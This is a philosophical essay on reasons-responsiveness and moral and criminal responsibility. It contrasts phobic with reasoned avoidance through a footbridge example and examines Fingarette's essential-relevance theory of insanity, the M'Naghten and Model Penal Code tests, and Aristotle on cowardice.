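# Reasons-responsiveness and the difference between reasoned and phobic avoidance

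## What it means to respond to reasons

Reasons-responsiveness is the capacity to recognise the considerations for and against an action and to act on them, so that a person's conduct would change if those considerations changed. Philosophers and criminal lawyers use the idea to explain why people are responsible for some of their actions but not others. Phobias are a standard test case because a person with a phobia often knows what she ought to do and nobody is stopping her, but she still does not do it.

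A walker has broken his ankle on the far side of a high footbridge over a gorge. Two of his friends, Carl and Petra, reach the near side a few minutes apart. It is windy and the bridge sways a little, but people cross it every day. Carl looks down, thinks that he might slip and that somebody else will surely come along, and turns back. Petra has a phobia of heights. She believes that the bridge is safe enough and that she ought to cross, and she would say so if asked. She takes two steps onto the planks, her heart pounding, and turns back too.

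Carl and Petra retreat in much the same way, and both leave the friend lying there. Yet most people would call Carl a coward and would hesitate to blame Petra. The usual explanation is that Carl's retreat is reasoned avoidance and Petra's is phobic avoidance. Reasoned avoidance depends on the agent's view of the reasons, even when that view is as poor as Carl's. In phobic avoidance, the agent is driven by a fear that persists even though she sees, as Petra does, that the reasons are against it. Whether this explanation is right, and whether it excuses Petra, depends on what a reason is and what counts as responding to one.

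### Reasons, apparent reasons and causes

A reason for acting is a consideration that counts for or against doing something, whether or not anyone notices it. The friend's broken ankle is a reason for Carl to cross the bridge, and the bridge's sway is a reason not to. Both reasons are *pro tanto*, meaning that each has some weight but can be outweighed, and what Carl ought to do depends on how they weigh against each other. Most philosophers take such reasons to be facts about the situation, not states of mind. *Reasons for Action* (2016), in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, sets out their argument that only what is the case can favour an action. If the friend is faking the injury, his ankle gives nobody a reason to cross.

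Carl might still act sensibly in crossing, since he would believe that he had a reason. Some philosophers call this a subjective or apparent reason. Conversely, a fact can count against crossing without Carl knowing it. Suppose a bolt under the third plank has rusted through and nobody could have known. A fully informed adviser would mention the bolt, but it doesn't help Carl's defence, because it played no part in his turning back. Philosophers disagree about whether a wholly unforeseeable fact can bear on what someone ought to do, but judgements of blame tend to depend on what the person knew or believed.

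What moved Carl is another separate matter. The encyclopedia's example is Othello, who kills Desdemona in the false belief that she has been unfaithful. No fact about her favoured the killing. He acted in light of her supposed infidelity, and his belief in it explains the act. Carl's reason for turning back was likewise that he might slip. A full explanation might also mention a bad night's sleep or a childhood fall, but neither was his reason. Nor does a person act on every reason he knows he has. Carl may have promised to be home by six, and may say so afterwards, even though the promise played no part in his decision.

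Petra is harder to classify. Her fear explains why she turned back, but an emotion is not itself a consideration in light of which anyone acts, so we have to look for a thought behind it. "I might fall" is a poor candidate, because she does not think a fall is at all likely. A better one is "If I go on, this panic will get worse," which is true. If she turned back in light of that, she acted for a reason, and she is somewhat like Carl, who also put his own comfort ahead of the ankle. Anyone who wants to distinguish sharply between the two walkers has to address this possibility, and much of the later argument about phobias depends on it.

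### Recognising a reason and acting on it

The philosophers John Martin Fischer and Mark Ravizza, whose 1998 book gave the subject much of its vocabulary, divide responsiveness into receptivity and reactivity. Todd and Tognazzini (2008), in *A Problem for Guidance Control*, describe receptivity as the ability to see that certain facts about a situation count for or against a course of action. Reactivity is, in Fischer and Ravizza's words, a "capacity to translate reasons into choices" and then into behaviour. The philosophers Victoria McGeer and Philip Pettit similarly describe responsiveness as registering reasons and acting on them.

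If Petra's account of herself is accurate, only her reactivity fails. She sees the reason to cross and ranks it correctly, but she does not cross. Ivor, another walker, fails in the opposite way. He is untroubled by heights and crosses bridges whenever he sees a point in it. He hears the shouting and understands that the man is in pain, but he cannot see that the pain is a reason to do anything. It seems no more relevant to him than the colour of the man's coat, so he walks home. A walker who missed the shouts because he was wearing headphones would also walk home, but out of ignorance, and his receptivity might be intact.

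Todd and Tognazzini constructed a narrower case of the same kind. Their character Tony recognises everyone's pain except yours as a reason not to slap them, and his ability to act on the reasons he recognises is intact. They judge that Tony is not responsible for slapping you, because he could not have recognised the reason against it. They expect some readers to blame him if his motive is vicious, so they stipulate that he slaps you only to amuse his friends. Readers may similarly disagree about whether Ivor is missing a faculty or is callous.

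Both halves of Carl's capacity to respond to reasons work. He takes the ankle into account but gives it too little weight. He is using the capacity poorly, but this doesn't indicate that he lacks it.

### Why a single act proves nothing

Receptivity and reactivity are capacities, so they extend beyond what an agent does on any one occasion. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* (2022) offers a rough formula, on which an agent does something in a reasons-responsive way if and only if she would refrain from it in a range of possible situations in which she had sufficient reason to refrain. For example, Emma, who is playing a video game, is responsive if she would stop should her best friend ring and ask her to drive him to hospital, and this can be true even if he never rings.

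One can run the same test at the bridge by changing the facts and keeping the walkers the same. If there were a net under the planks, Carl would cross. He might also cross if he were told that nobody else would pass before dark. Petra would agree that the net made the bridge even safer, but she still would not cross.

Todd and Tognazzini use a concert ticket to explain why it is difficult to say how wide the range of situations must be. A man pays $50 to hear the Los Angeles Philharmonic. Had the ticket cost $5 million, he would have recognised the price as a sufficient reason not to buy it. But if he would have failed to recognise this at $6 million, his recognition at $5 million would seem like a fluke, so Fischer and Ravizza require the recognitions to form an understandable pattern. They require less for action. There need only be one possible situation in which the agent sees sufficient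 reason to do otherwise and does otherwise *for that reason*, with the same kind of process at work in him. Petra crossing in her sleep would not count. They call the combination moderate reasons-responsiveness.

One act therefore cannot show whether a person is responsive to reasons. Carl and Petra both turn back. Crossing would not have proved much either, since a daredevil who would walk over rotten planks for no purpose crosses this bridge as promptly as a brave friend does. Failing to do what the reasons favour does not show that someone lacks the capacity, any more than running one red light shows that a driver cannot see red. The evidence is a pattern that includes what the person did at other bridges, what happened when somebody put up a net, and how well his explanations fit the rest of his conduct. A court judging a single past act has to infer the pattern from whatever else it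 can learn.

Many philosophers believe that a person's freedom depends only on how his act actually came about. The philosopher Carolina Sartorio asks why, if so, it should matter what he would have done in a situation that never arose. In her example, Frank shoots his enemy Furt out of revenge, but would have held his fire had he learned that Furt had five children depending on him. Insensitive Frank shoots an enemy from the same motive, but would have fired even if he had learned the same about him. The causes of the two killings could be alike in every relevant respect.

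Sartorio's own solution is to count absences as causes, so that the lack of any dependent children helped cause Frank's shot but not the other man's. The problem is that too many absences then count as causes. *Reasons-Responsiveness and the Challenge of Irrelevance* points out that the absence of brutal intruders would be a cause of a person's spending the weekend at home. The paper's alternative draws on the philosopher David Lewis's view that explaining an event means giving information about its causal history. Learning that Frank was responsive tells us something about how his shot came about, even though nothing tested his responsiveness.

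That is the simpler reply, and it fits ordinary cases well. A stopped clock and a running clock may both show five. Their mechanisms differ at that moment, and we can find the difference by asking what each would show at six. Carl and Petra are in any case an easier pair than the two Franks, because calculation and panic are already different processes that lead to a retreat.

### Agent, action, blame

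People who ask whether a phobic "really acts" may have any of three questions in mind, and the answers can come apart.

One question is whether something is an agent at all. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Agency* defines an agent as a being with the capacity to act, and agency as the exercise of that capacity. On the standard conception, this means the capacity to act intentionally. Carl and Petra both qualify, and on a generous reading so do many animals. Murphy and Washington (2022), in *Agency in Mental Illness and Cognitive Disability*, give the example of a dog that sits and begs because she wants the cheese. She acts with a purpose, but nobody holds her morally responsible for it. Murphy and Washington therefore separate this thin kind of agency from the richer kind that makes someone a suitable object of moral appraisal, which involves the ability to discern and respond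 to reasons.

Another question is whether a particular piece of conduct is the agent's action. If Petra had fainted on the bridge, her fall would have been something that happened to her, but she turned round and walked. On the standard causal theory of action, which dates from Donald Davidson's work in the 1960s, conduct is an intentional action when the agent's desires, beliefs and intentions cause it in the right way. Petra wanted to get off the bridge and believed that turning back would get her off it, so her retreat very probably counts as an intentional action. Anyone who denies that phobic avoidance is an exercise of agency must therefore mean something richer by "agency" than intentional action, and should explain what that is.

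The remaining question is whether Petra is to blame. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Responsibility* describes responsibility as the relation to one's own conduct that makes it proper for others to hold one to account for it. Murphy and Washington describe two ways this relation can fail. An exemption applies to someone who lacks the psychological capacities required for moral agency, such as a small child. An excuse applies to an otherwise responsible person whose circumstances make it unfair to hold her to a demand that would normally apply. If Petra escapes blame, it is because she has an excuse, since her phobia concerns heights and leaves her answerable for nearly everything else she does.

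Excuses may also be partial. Murphy and Washington report a case devised by Benjamin Kozuch and Michael McKenna, in which Jane's anxiety overwhelms her until she says something cruel to a co-worker. Kozuch and McKenna argue that even if Jane could not help herself, she still owes an apology once she has recovered, a "moral residue" of the original duty. By the same argument, Petra should at least telephone for help. Coates and Swenson (2012), in *Reasons-responsiveness and degrees of responsibility*, extend Fischer and Ravizza's account to allow for such degrees, tying how responsible a person is to how far she can recognise and react to the reasons.

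### What "phobia" and "cowardice" mean

*Specific Phobias* (Barnhill, 2026) lists the current clinical criteria for a specific phobia from the DSM-5-TR, the American Psychiatric Association's diagnostic manual. The person has had a marked fear of a specific object or situation for at least six months. The object or situation nearly always triggers the fear at once, and the person actively avoids it. The fear is out of proportion to the actual danger, allowing for social and cultural norms, and it causes significant distress or significantly harms the person's social or working life. About 8% of women and 3% of men have a specific phobia in any twelve-month period.

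No criterion on this list includes an inability to act. The World Health Organization's classification, in ICD-11's *6B03 Specific phobia* (2026), expressly covers people who endure the object with intense fear instead of avoiding it, so some people with Petra's diagnosis do cross bridges. The criteria also omit insight. Barnhill notes that sufferers typically recognise their fear as unreasonable, as Petra does. But a man who sincerely expects the bridge to collapse could also meet every criterion, and at least part of his trouble would lie in receptivity. Murphy and Washington accordingly agree with the philosophers Josh May and Matt King that we cannot infer from a mental disorder alone that someone is less responsible. Responsibility depends on how the symptoms affected the particular person in the particular situation.

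Cowardice is an everyday term, not a clinical one, for the fault of giving one's own danger or discomfort too much weight against what one ought to do. A tourist who declines to cross just for the view is cautious rather than cowardly, because the tourist has no obligation to cross. The word "coward" therefore implies blame in a way that "phobic" does not. Someone who calls Carl a coward and Petra phobic has already made a judgment about blame, and still needs to argue for it.

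### The main positions

The causal theory of action is an account of which events are actions and, by extension, which beings are agents. Its defenders need not take a view on blame. Three other positions bear more directly on the two walkers. Herbert Fingarette, a philosopher of criminal law, ties responsibility to the capacity to respond to what is essentially relevant, meaning the features of a situation that, by shared norms, anyone acting rationally must take into account. Fischer and Ravizza, also concerned with blame, hold that a person is responsible for an act only if it came from a process, or "mechanism", that is his own and is moderately responsive to reasons. Harry Frankfurt focuses instead on the structure of the will. He holds that persons differ from other agents in caring which of their desires move them, so his theory bears on what kind of agent someone is and whether an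 action is fully her own.

Philosophers who accept the same theory may still disagree about phobias. Some hold that Petra's fear takes away her ability to cross, and others that she keeps the ability but would suffer greatly in using it.

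## Fingarette's criterion of essential relevance

Herbert Fingarette came to the subject through criminal law. English and American judges had agreed for centuries that some defendants were too mad to punish, but they had no settled account of why madness should excuse them. In *The Meaning of Criminal Insanity* (1972), Fingarette looked for the idea judges had been trying to express in their various tests of insanity. He concluded that it was a kind of irrationality in which a person cannot respond to what is essentially relevant in his situation.

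### The legal tests

In 1843 Daniel M'Naghten, who believed that the Tory party was persecuting him, shot and killed Edward Drummond, mistaking him for the prime minister, Robert Peel. A jury acquitted M'Naghten as insane. After an outcry, the House of Lords put questions to the judges, whose answers became the M'Naghten Rules. Yannoulidis (2003), in *Mental Illness, Rationality, and Criminal Responsibility*, explains that to succeed under the Rules, a defendant must show that a "disease of the mind" left him either not knowing the nature and quality of his act or not knowing that it was wrong.

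Critics objected that someone might know an act is wrong and still be unable to stop himself. In 1886 Alabama's highest court extended the insanity defence to a person who knew right from wrong but, because of mental disease, could no longer choose between them. This became the irresistible-impulse test. Some lawyers disliked the name because people can also lose control gradually.

The American Law Institute, which drafts model statutes for legislatures to adopt, combined the two ideas in its Model Penal Code of 1962. Under the Code, a defendant is not responsible if mental disease or defect leaves him without substantial capacity either to appreciate that his conduct is criminal or to conform it to the law. The word "substantial" allows for a partial loss of capacity. The drafters preferred "appreciate" to "know" so that a jury could consider whether the defendant understood this emotionally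 as well as intellectually. Legislatures have since adopted different parts of the test. The New York statute in Open Casebook's *Insanity*, for example, covers a defendant who could not know or appreciate that his conduct was wrong, but has no clause about control.

All these tests depend on "mental disease" or something like it, which sounds like a medical term. In a 1966 article, *The Concept of Mental Disease in Criminal Law Insanity Tests*, Fingarette looked for the medical definition and found that psychiatrists did not have one. Some equated mental disease with psychosis, some with any condition that psychiatrists treat, and others thought that there was no such entity. He recalls a 1957 case in which psychiatrists from a Washington hospital testified. When the court adjourned on Friday, the hospital did not regard psychopathic personality as a mental disease. By Monday morning it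 had officially decided to classify it as one, and the psychiatrists changed their testimony.

In the 1972 book, Fingarette argues that "mental disease", as courts use it, is a legal and moral notion. He compares it to adequate eyesight, which means something different for a driving licence than for a jeweller's work. On his view, a criminal court needs to decide whether the defendant's mind left him able to act rationally. Once a jury has decided that, it learns nothing more by asking whether he also had a mental disease.

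### Four throws of a rock

On Fingarette's definition, a person is insane when his conduct is irrational because of a grave defect in his capacity for rational conduct, and that defect is, at least for the time being, an inherent part of his mental makeup. Senseless conduct is therefore not enough, since sane people do senseless things. Being badly misled by other people would presumably not be enough either, because the fault would lie in the person's information, not his mind.

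For criminal trials, Fingarette narrows this further. The defendant must have substantially lacked the capacity to act rationally with respect to the criminality of his conduct, by which Fingarette means the capacity "to respond relevantly to relevance so far as criminality is concerned". Fingarette explains this through four versions of one story, which Camp (2002) sets out in order in *An examination of revisionist theories in criminal insanity jurisprudence*.

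Jones is walking in a park and throws a rock into some bushes without really thinking. We might call this non-rational, but Fingarette points out that we would not call it irrational, because nothing about it is crazy or bizarre. Irrationality must therefore be something other than a lack of reasoning. Otherwise, most of what people do in a day, including scratching and humming, would count as irrational.

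Suppose that just before he throws, Jones sees Smith moving about in the bushes, so he throws the rock in another direction. Smith's presence is essentially relevant because, by norms Jones shares with the rest of us, anyone about to throw a rock has to take account of a person in its path. Jones changes his throw because Smith is there, so in Fingarette's terms he has responded relevantly. He can do this without going through an argument or reciting a rule to himself.

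In another version Jones sees Smith, knows what the rock may do to him and, perhaps in a bad mood, throws it anyway because he does not care. Fingarette thinks it natural to call this throw rational and malicious, and much of his theory depends on that judgement. Jones responds wickedly to Smith's presence, but he does respond. He has noticed a man in the way and decided what to do about it, which is why "malicious" is the right word for him. If responding to a relevant fact meant responding as one should, every wrongdoer would have failed to respond, and the theory would excuse them all.

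Fingarette writes that the ability to act rationally with respect to criminality is not the same as obeying the law or even respecting it. If every rational person obeyed the law, there would be no point in having courts. A criminal may be stupid, greedy, ruthless or impulsive without having lost his reason. Once we decide that someone has lost his reason, we stop calling him imprudent or immoral, because those words are criticisms of how a person has used a capacity he has.

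In the last version, Jones believes that people are pursuing him and trying to assassinate him. He sees Smith appear in the bushes and immediately throws the rock at him. This Jones is sensitive to his surroundings too, since he would probably have kept hold of the rock if the bushes had been empty. Throwing it may even be reasonable given his belief that Smith is an assassin, but he cannot respond to Smith as just a man in a park.

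Fingarette says "cannot" because Jones's belief is fanatical and he holds it in the face of everything, unlike a man who is merely stubborn and mistaken. If a friend had falsely told Jones that there was a gunman in the bushes, Jones might have thrown the same rock out of the same belief, but he would have dropped the belief when the friend confessed. The deluded Jones would keep it, and might well conclude that the friend was in on the plot. As with the walkers at the footbridge, we cannot see the difference in the single throw and have to look at what would happen if the evidence changed.

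### Why emotions and desires count

Fingarette thinks a narrow reading of the M'Naghten Rules, on which a jury considers only what the defendant knew, leaves out too much. On his account, the norms of rationality cover sound inference and also which emotions, moods, attitudes and desires are suitable in a given situation. He argues for this mainly from three cases in which the defendants knew what they were doing.

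James Hadfield, a soldier, tried to kill King George III in 1800. He believed that God had destined him to save mankind by becoming a martyr, and he wanted the state to execute him. His plan would only work if attacking the king was a capital crime, so he could hardly have been ignorant of the law. The court found him not guilty, but a jury that applied the M'Naghten Rules literally, taking "wrong" to mean illegal, would have had to convict him.

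The Rules could be defended here by reading "wrong" as the High Court of Australia did. Yannoulidis reports that the court took it to mean wrong by the ordinary standards of reasonable people, and Hadfield may have thought that reasonable people would approve if they knew what God had told him. But the court added that the main question was whether the accused could "reason about the matter with a moderate degree of sense and composure", which is close to Fingarette's question and goes well beyond whether the accused knew some fact.

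The second defendant was a mother who suffered from psychosis after childbirth. After her first child was born, she had thoughts of killing it but did not act on them. She recovered within weeks and led a normal life for four years. Eight weeks after the birth of her second child, deeply depressed and convinced that the baby faced a life of nothing but suffering and sin, she strangled it. Fingarette stresses how competently she acted. She had a clear aim, made sure nobody would disturb her, and tried to make the death quick and relatively painless. She knew what she was doing and very likely knew that it was a crime. Her mood had made death look like a kindness, so the fact that this was her child, which ought to have held her back, seemed to be a reason for killing it.

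The remaining case is Albert Fish, who murdered and ate children and stuck sharp objects into his own body. According to Fingarette, Fish's intellect and perception were never substantially impaired, no manic or depressed mood seems to have dominated him, and he knew that his acts were against the law and public morality. He was sane under the M'Naghten Rules, the irresistible-impulse test and the Model Penal Code. Fingarette nevertheless calls him the paradigm of insanity, because his desires and emotional reactions were so distorted that he could not act rationally when they were involved.

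Hadfield and the mother are better evidence for Fingarette's theory than Fish is. Almost everyone would excuse the first two, and Fingarette is right that a list of what they knew would not explain why. Fish's case can illustrate the theory, but it is poor evidence for it, because Fingarette wants a definition of insanity to agree with our clear intuitions, and intuitions about Fish are not clear. A court had found him sane, and a reader who thinks of him as an exceptionally evil man is not making an obvious mistake.

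### "He could not control himself"

People often say that someone like the mother could not help it, but Fingarette does not take this literally, since she controlled her movements, her timing and her preparations. He argues that when we say a man could not control himself, we usually mean that he controlled what he was doing but that it was largely inconsistent with his other usual inclinations. The judges who developed the irresistible-impulse test took such remarks literally. Fingarette thinks a metaphor has misled the lawyers, who picture a desire as a force and the will as a governor, and then suppose that the force may be too strong for the governor to hold.

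On Fingarette's account, we describe the same incapacity differently depending on where the irrationality is most obvious. In the mother's case it is most obvious in her motive, so we say that she could not control herself, and in Hadfield's it is most obvious in his beliefs, so we say that he did not really understand what he was doing. If this is right, the Model Penal Code's separate clauses about appreciating and conforming both describe this incapacity indirectly, and a jury would do better to consider it directly.

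This describes the mother well, but "usual inclinations" are a poor test of insanity. A thrifty man who loses his savings at a casino one night has acted against his usual inclinations, and he may well say that he could not control himself, but nobody would call him insane. Fish killed habitually, so he was not acting out of character. A departure from someone's normal conduct is at best a sign that something has interfered with his reason.

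*Evil or Ill?*, by the philosopher Lawrie Reznek, contains the fullest criticism of Fingarette that Camp discusses. Reznek thinks the law needs a clause about control, and he points to automatism, as when someone lashes out during an epileptic fit or while sleepwalking. This is not much of a difficulty for Fingarette. As Yannoulidis notes, the law treats such movements as involuntary, not as acts for which anyone could be liable, so the person does not need to show that he acted irrationally.

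Reznek's other cases involve people who do act. He believes that premenstrual syndrome can greatly weaken some women's control over their impulses. He admits that it is hard to tell a loss of control from ordinary anger, and suggests that courts should decide in each case what reason ought to have stopped the defendant. In his example, not everyone who eats cake despite the heartburn has lost control, but if someone eats it knowing that it contains cyanide, we can reasonably conclude that he was unable to stop. This proposal is sensible, but it makes control depend on whether a good enough reason would change a person's conduct, which Fingarette could accept with little alteration. The legal scholar Stephen Morse also prefers to speak of rationality, while the philosopher David Brink defends a separate volitional capacity to make one's conduct follow one's judgement.

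### Disability of mind

Fingarette and his daughter Ann Fingarette Hasse, a lawyer, revised the theory in *Mental Disabilities and Criminal Responsibility* (1979). The courts had by then developed separate doctrines for insanity, intoxication and diminished capacity that did not fit together. Fingarette and Hasse proposed replacing them with a single defence, disability of mind. *The Disability of Mind Doctrine* (Fingarette, 1985) lists mental disease, intoxication, trauma and organic damage among the conditions the defence covers. Whether the defendant is excused depends on whether he could take into account, in a practical way, how the basic norms of criminal law applied to what he was doing, and not on what caused the disability.

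Machan, in *A Revision on the Doctrine of Disability of Mind*, quotes the philosopher Hugo Bedau's summary of how a trial would go. The jury would decide whether the defendant committed the offence, and then whether he had a disability of mind that affected his culpability. If he did, they would consider whether he was to blame for getting into that condition and whether he was still in it. The defence would have to prove the disability. Psychiatrists could describe the defendant's condition in as much detail as they liked, but would not present the jury with a diagnosis as though it settled the matter.

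Two of these changes improve the original criterion. First, disability of mind can be partial. A defendant whose capacity was damaged but not overwhelmed would be guilty and receive a lighter punishment, so the jury would no longer have to choose between full responsibility and none. Second, the jury considers how the disability arose. Suppose a man drinks until he can no longer respond to anything relevant and then kills somebody. The 1972 formula concerns his mental makeup at the time of the act, which suggests an acquittal. Under the revised doctrine, the jury could convict him of reckless or negligent homicide because he was responsible for getting drunk.

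Fingarette and Hasse said more about the norms that rational people share, and this caused them trouble. They describe a "minimum shared background-nexus of basic perceptions and values", which includes the recognition that murder is evil. They say that someone who can kill without sensing any need for an excuse or justification has no "inner touchstone" for assessing his conduct.

Bedau objected that the doctrine is circular, because Fingarette and Hasse gloss "rational" as "responsible" and so cannot use rationality to explain responsibility. Their wording is careless, but it does only limited harm to the doctrine, since the Jones cases give "rational" some content that doesn't depend on responsibility. We don't have to decide whether to hold the deluded Jones responsible before we can tell that he is unable to see Smith as a passer-by.

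Machan raises a more serious problem. If a rational person must recognise that murder is evil, then people who have lost sight of this are not rational and have an excuse. But whole societies have been blind to the wrongness of racism or have placed little value on human life, and we blame their members for that blindness. Machan also mentions John Hinckley, who shot President Reagan to impress a woman he was infatuated with. Hinckley may have become so preoccupied with her that he put the value of Reagan's life out of his mind. It would be odd if doing so excused him.

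Machan's solution is to separate lacking a capacity from failing to use it. He cites the legal philosopher H. L. A. Hart, who held that a person deserves blame for failing to inform himself, not for the resulting ignorance. People can choose whether to pay attention, and on Machan's view Hinckley may well have chosen not to. This repair takes the doctrine back to the case of the callous Jones, who also had a capacity he did not put to good use. Fingarette and Hasse would have done better not to make a moral belief part of the test.

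Others doubt that the law needs any special doctrine here. Slobogin, in *An End to Insanity*, argues that mental disorder should matter only where it bears on other excuses. Kansas has abolished its insanity defence, so a defendant there can use mental illness only to show that he lacked the mental state the crime requires, such as an intention to kill. Felthous (2021), in *Rationality Was Lost on the United States Supreme Court*, criticises the Court for upholding the Kansas law and for overlooking how fundamental rationality is to criminal responsibility. Fingarette and Hasse would keep a separate defence because, they argue, most insane offenders know what they are doing and choose to do it. Hadfield, for example, certainly intended to shoot at the king, and would have been guilty if intention were all that mattered.

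### Whose values?

Reznek's main objection concerns the norms. He distinguishes formal rationality, which we judge by the beliefs and values a person has, from substantive rationality, which we judge by those he ought to have. Hadfield was formally rational, since he wanted the state to execute him and attacking the king was a good way to bring that about. To call him irrational, Fingarette has to say that Hadfield's beliefs and aims were defective. Reznek argues that this requires an objective ranking of values, which is controversial and very hard to justify in particular cases.

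He also thinks that the ranking would excuse far too many people. Criminals steal and murder because they do not care enough about the suffering they cause, which means they have bad values. If bad values show that a person cannot respond to what is relevant, then all criminals are insane. Camp develops the point with a thief who steals every watch he can because he believes that society has treated him unfairly and owes him. The thief's emotions and desires are distorted, as Fish's are, so if the thief has no excuse, it is unclear why Fish should have one.

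Fingarette has a good answer about the thief. The callous Jones also has bad values, and he is sane. The thief also has a justification, though a poor one. By telling himself that he deserves the watches, he concedes that taking other people's property needs some explanation. He presumably also waits until nobody is looking. He can therefore respond to the relevant facts, even though he does so badly.

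Fish is a harder case because Fingarette's formula is ambiguous. Someone may respond to the criminality of an act only by taking the police into account, or he may respond to what makes the act a crime, which in the case of murder is that it kills somebody. If the first is enough, a psychopath who wipes off his fingerprints is sane, and so was Fish if he took similar care. If the victim's death has to matter to the killer, Fish may well have been insane. But then the callous Jones may have been insane too, since Smith's safety did not matter to him.

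Fingarette therefore needs to distinguish not caring from being unable to care. Jones was in a bad mood and could easily have thrown the rock elsewhere on another day, whereas a child's suffering may never have been able to stop Fish. Fingarette and Hasse would count a psychopath as criminally irrational if he shows a "chronic generalized failure to develop human relationships" and cannot respond with feeling to the agony or death of others. The evidence would have to come from his life as a whole and not only from his crimes. The Model Penal Code similarly excludes an abnormality that shows itself only in repeated criminal or antisocial conduct. Fingarette and Hasse also mention people who have deliberately cultivated their callousness until it became deep-rooted. Such a person, like the drunk, could presumably be to blame for the origin of his disability.

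Even with these limits, the result is uncomfortable, because a man who is sometimes cruel is guilty, while one who has always been cruel may have a defence. Reznek thinks psychopaths are clearly sane. A defender of Fingarette can reply that all excuses based on incapacity work this way. We excuse a small child because it cannot yet understand death, and we don't think the excuse is weaker when the child understands less. That reply is consistent but will persuade only those who already believe that the psychopath lacks something comparable to what the child lacks.

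The complaint about values applies to Reznek as well. His test excuses a mentally ill defendant who was unable to appreciate what he was doing or whether it was wrong, who was unable to control himself, or whom illness had transformed from a good character into an evil one. A jury could not apply the last clause without deciding what makes a character good. Reznek concedes that judging control also depends on our moral point of view, because we must choose a reason that ought to have stopped the defendant. The two theories will also lead to the same verdict in many cases. Camp applies both to Andrea Yates, who drowned her five children in Texas in 2001 after years of severe mental illness and had hallucinated that Satan was living in her. The jury at her first trial convicted her because it found that she knew right from wrong. Camp concludes that both Fingarette and Reznek would have acquitted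 her.

Yannoulidis, too, denies that we can ascertain rationality objectively. He would ask instead whether a mental impairment had left the defendant unable to think of the reasons that society expects to be enough to keep people from committing the offence. To his credit, he openly admits that this standard is social. But Hadfield could think of those reasons, and quite possibly the mother could too. In this report's terms, his is a thin test of receptivity, because a person can think of a reason even if it carries no weight with him.

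### Eccentrics and dissenters

A standard that appeals to shared norms may cover people who are merely odd. Camp imagines that M'Naghten had a habit of soiling himself whenever he heard a chickadee sing. A juror might reason that no sane man would do that, and so acquit him of killing Drummond. Camp answers that in practice jurors would count only extremely bizarre conduct. This is not very reassuring, since the habit is extremely bizarre.

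Fingarette's own formula, which requires the incapacity to relate to the criminality of the conduct, gives a better answer. The chickadee has nothing to do with the shooting. M'Naghten's belief that the Tories meant to kill him is relevant because it determined how he saw the man he shot. A recluse who talks to his furniture and dresses for the wrong season can still notice that a wallet belongs to somebody else, so his eccentricity is no excuse if he takes it. Jurors may misapply the formula, and Fingarette makes this more likely by freely using words such as "bizarre" and "senseless". He should have used them only for the link between a fact and the defendant's response to it.

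Dissenters can be rational without sharing their community's values. A woman who hides a fugitive slave in her barn rejects a norm that her neighbours share and the law enforces, but she knows that she is breaking the law, considers what it requires and has an argument against it. Fingarette himself says that one can act rationally without respecting the law, so by his account she is as sane as the people who enforce it. A test that required her to accept the community's values would wrongly count her as irrational. This is another reason to prefer the Jones cases to the later talk of shared values. She needs to share only her neighbours' understanding of what calls for an answer, even if her own answer differs completely from theirs.

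### Two people who are afraid of spiders

Reznek's remaining counterexamples are meant to show that irrationality alone does not excuse anyone. In one, a man robs a bank because he believes money will make him happy, and he murders a teller. His belief may be irrational, but nobody would acquit him. This case does little to weaken Fingarette's criterion, because Fingarette lists greed and stupidity among the faults that leave a person's reason intact.

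The other two cases concern fear. Reznek borrows the philosopher Philippa Foot's view that an emotion is irrational if the belief it should rest on is irrational or missing, so a fear of black widow spiders is rational and a fear of harmless house spiders is not. Gertrude has an irrational fear of house spiders, and when someone shows her one, she attacks him. Reznek says she has an excuse if she believes her life is in danger. Bob has the same kind of fear. He fills his house with cyanide fumes to kill the spiders, knowing that this endangers other people, and somebody dies. Bob has no excuse. Since both fears are irrational, Reznek concludes that Gertrude's excuse must come from her ignorance.

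Camp argues that this story refutes Fingarette's criterion because the criterion must excuse anyone whose emotions are bizarre enough. But Fingarette requires an incapacity with respect to the criminality of the act, and nothing in the story suggests that Bob has one. His fear explains why he wants the spiders dead, but not why he decided to accept a danger to other people that he understood. He could have called an exterminator. Apart from his fear of spiders, he is much like the Jones who did not care about Smith.

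Gertrude's case does not settle the matter either. If she sincerely believes that the spider will kill her and no evidence could persuade her otherwise, she resembles the deluded Jones, and Fingarette can excuse her as readily as Reznek can. Neither example involves a person who sees the relevant fact, has no false belief about it and is too frightened to act on it. Suppose that Bob is bathing a neighbour's baby when a house spider drops onto the edge of the tub. He knows that the spider is harmless and that the baby may drown, but he runs out of the room. Reznek cannot attribute this to ignorance. Fingarette would have to establish whether the baby's danger could still affect what Bob did.

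## How cowardice differs from phobia

Aristotle, who gave the classic account of cowardice, thought that some frightened people were not cowards in the ordinary sense. Most onlookers, though, would think Bob fled the bathroom out of cowardice.

### The coward and the man who feared a weasel

In *Nicomachean Ethics*, Aristotle says the brave man fears the right things, from the right motive, in the right way and at the right time. The coward fears too much, and he fears the wrong things and in the wrong way. Aristotle allows that some things are terrible beyond human strength and that every sensible man fears them, so presumably nobody is a coward just for fearing those.

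On this account, running from something merely painful can also be cowardice. Aristotle says that a man who dies to escape poverty or love acts like a coward, because it is soft to run from what is troublesome. A person with a phobia often runs from the panic itself rather than from any injury he expects. If running from something painful is enough for cowardice, Aristotle's description may fit him too.

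The passage that people cite on phobias comes later, in Book VII, where Aristotle discusses incontinence (*akrasia*), which means acting against one's own judgement of what is best. He says that extreme states of cowardice, folly, self-indulgence or bad temper are either brutish or morbid. A man whose nature makes him fear everything, even the squeak of a mouse, has a brutish cowardice. The morbid example is a man who feared a weasel because of a disease. Aristotle places such conditions "beyond the limits of vice".

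The man with the mouse and the man with the weasel both have abnormal fears, but Aristotle attributes the first man's fear to his nature and the second man's to illness. This falls short of a distinction between cowards and phobics, because he does not say that the second man knew the weasel was harmless or was unable to stand his ground. He says that people can have brutish or morbid desires and resist them, and his example is the tyrant Phalaris, who may have held back a desire to eat a child. Someone who gives in to such a state is incontinent only "by analogy", and Aristotle doesn't say in this passage how much that person is to blame.

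The boundary between cowardice and phobia is not sharp either. Aristotle says in Book III that the ordinary coward "fears everything", and he says the same of the man who is afraid of mice. The fear of mice seems to fall outside ordinary vice because of its extremity and its origin. We cannot tell from either of these whether the frightened man could have responded to a reason to stay where he was.

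### A contrast derived from Fingarette

Fingarette's criterion can distinguish cowardice from phobia, though the contrast here is derived from the criterion, not reported from his work. A coward treats his duty much as the callous Jones treats Smith's presence in the bushes. He knows that other people depend on him, but he puts his own safety first. The phobic has an excuse only if he is more like the deluded Jones. On this derivation, a coward misuses his capacity to respond to what is essentially relevant, while a phobic lacks that capacity when dealing with the thing he fears.

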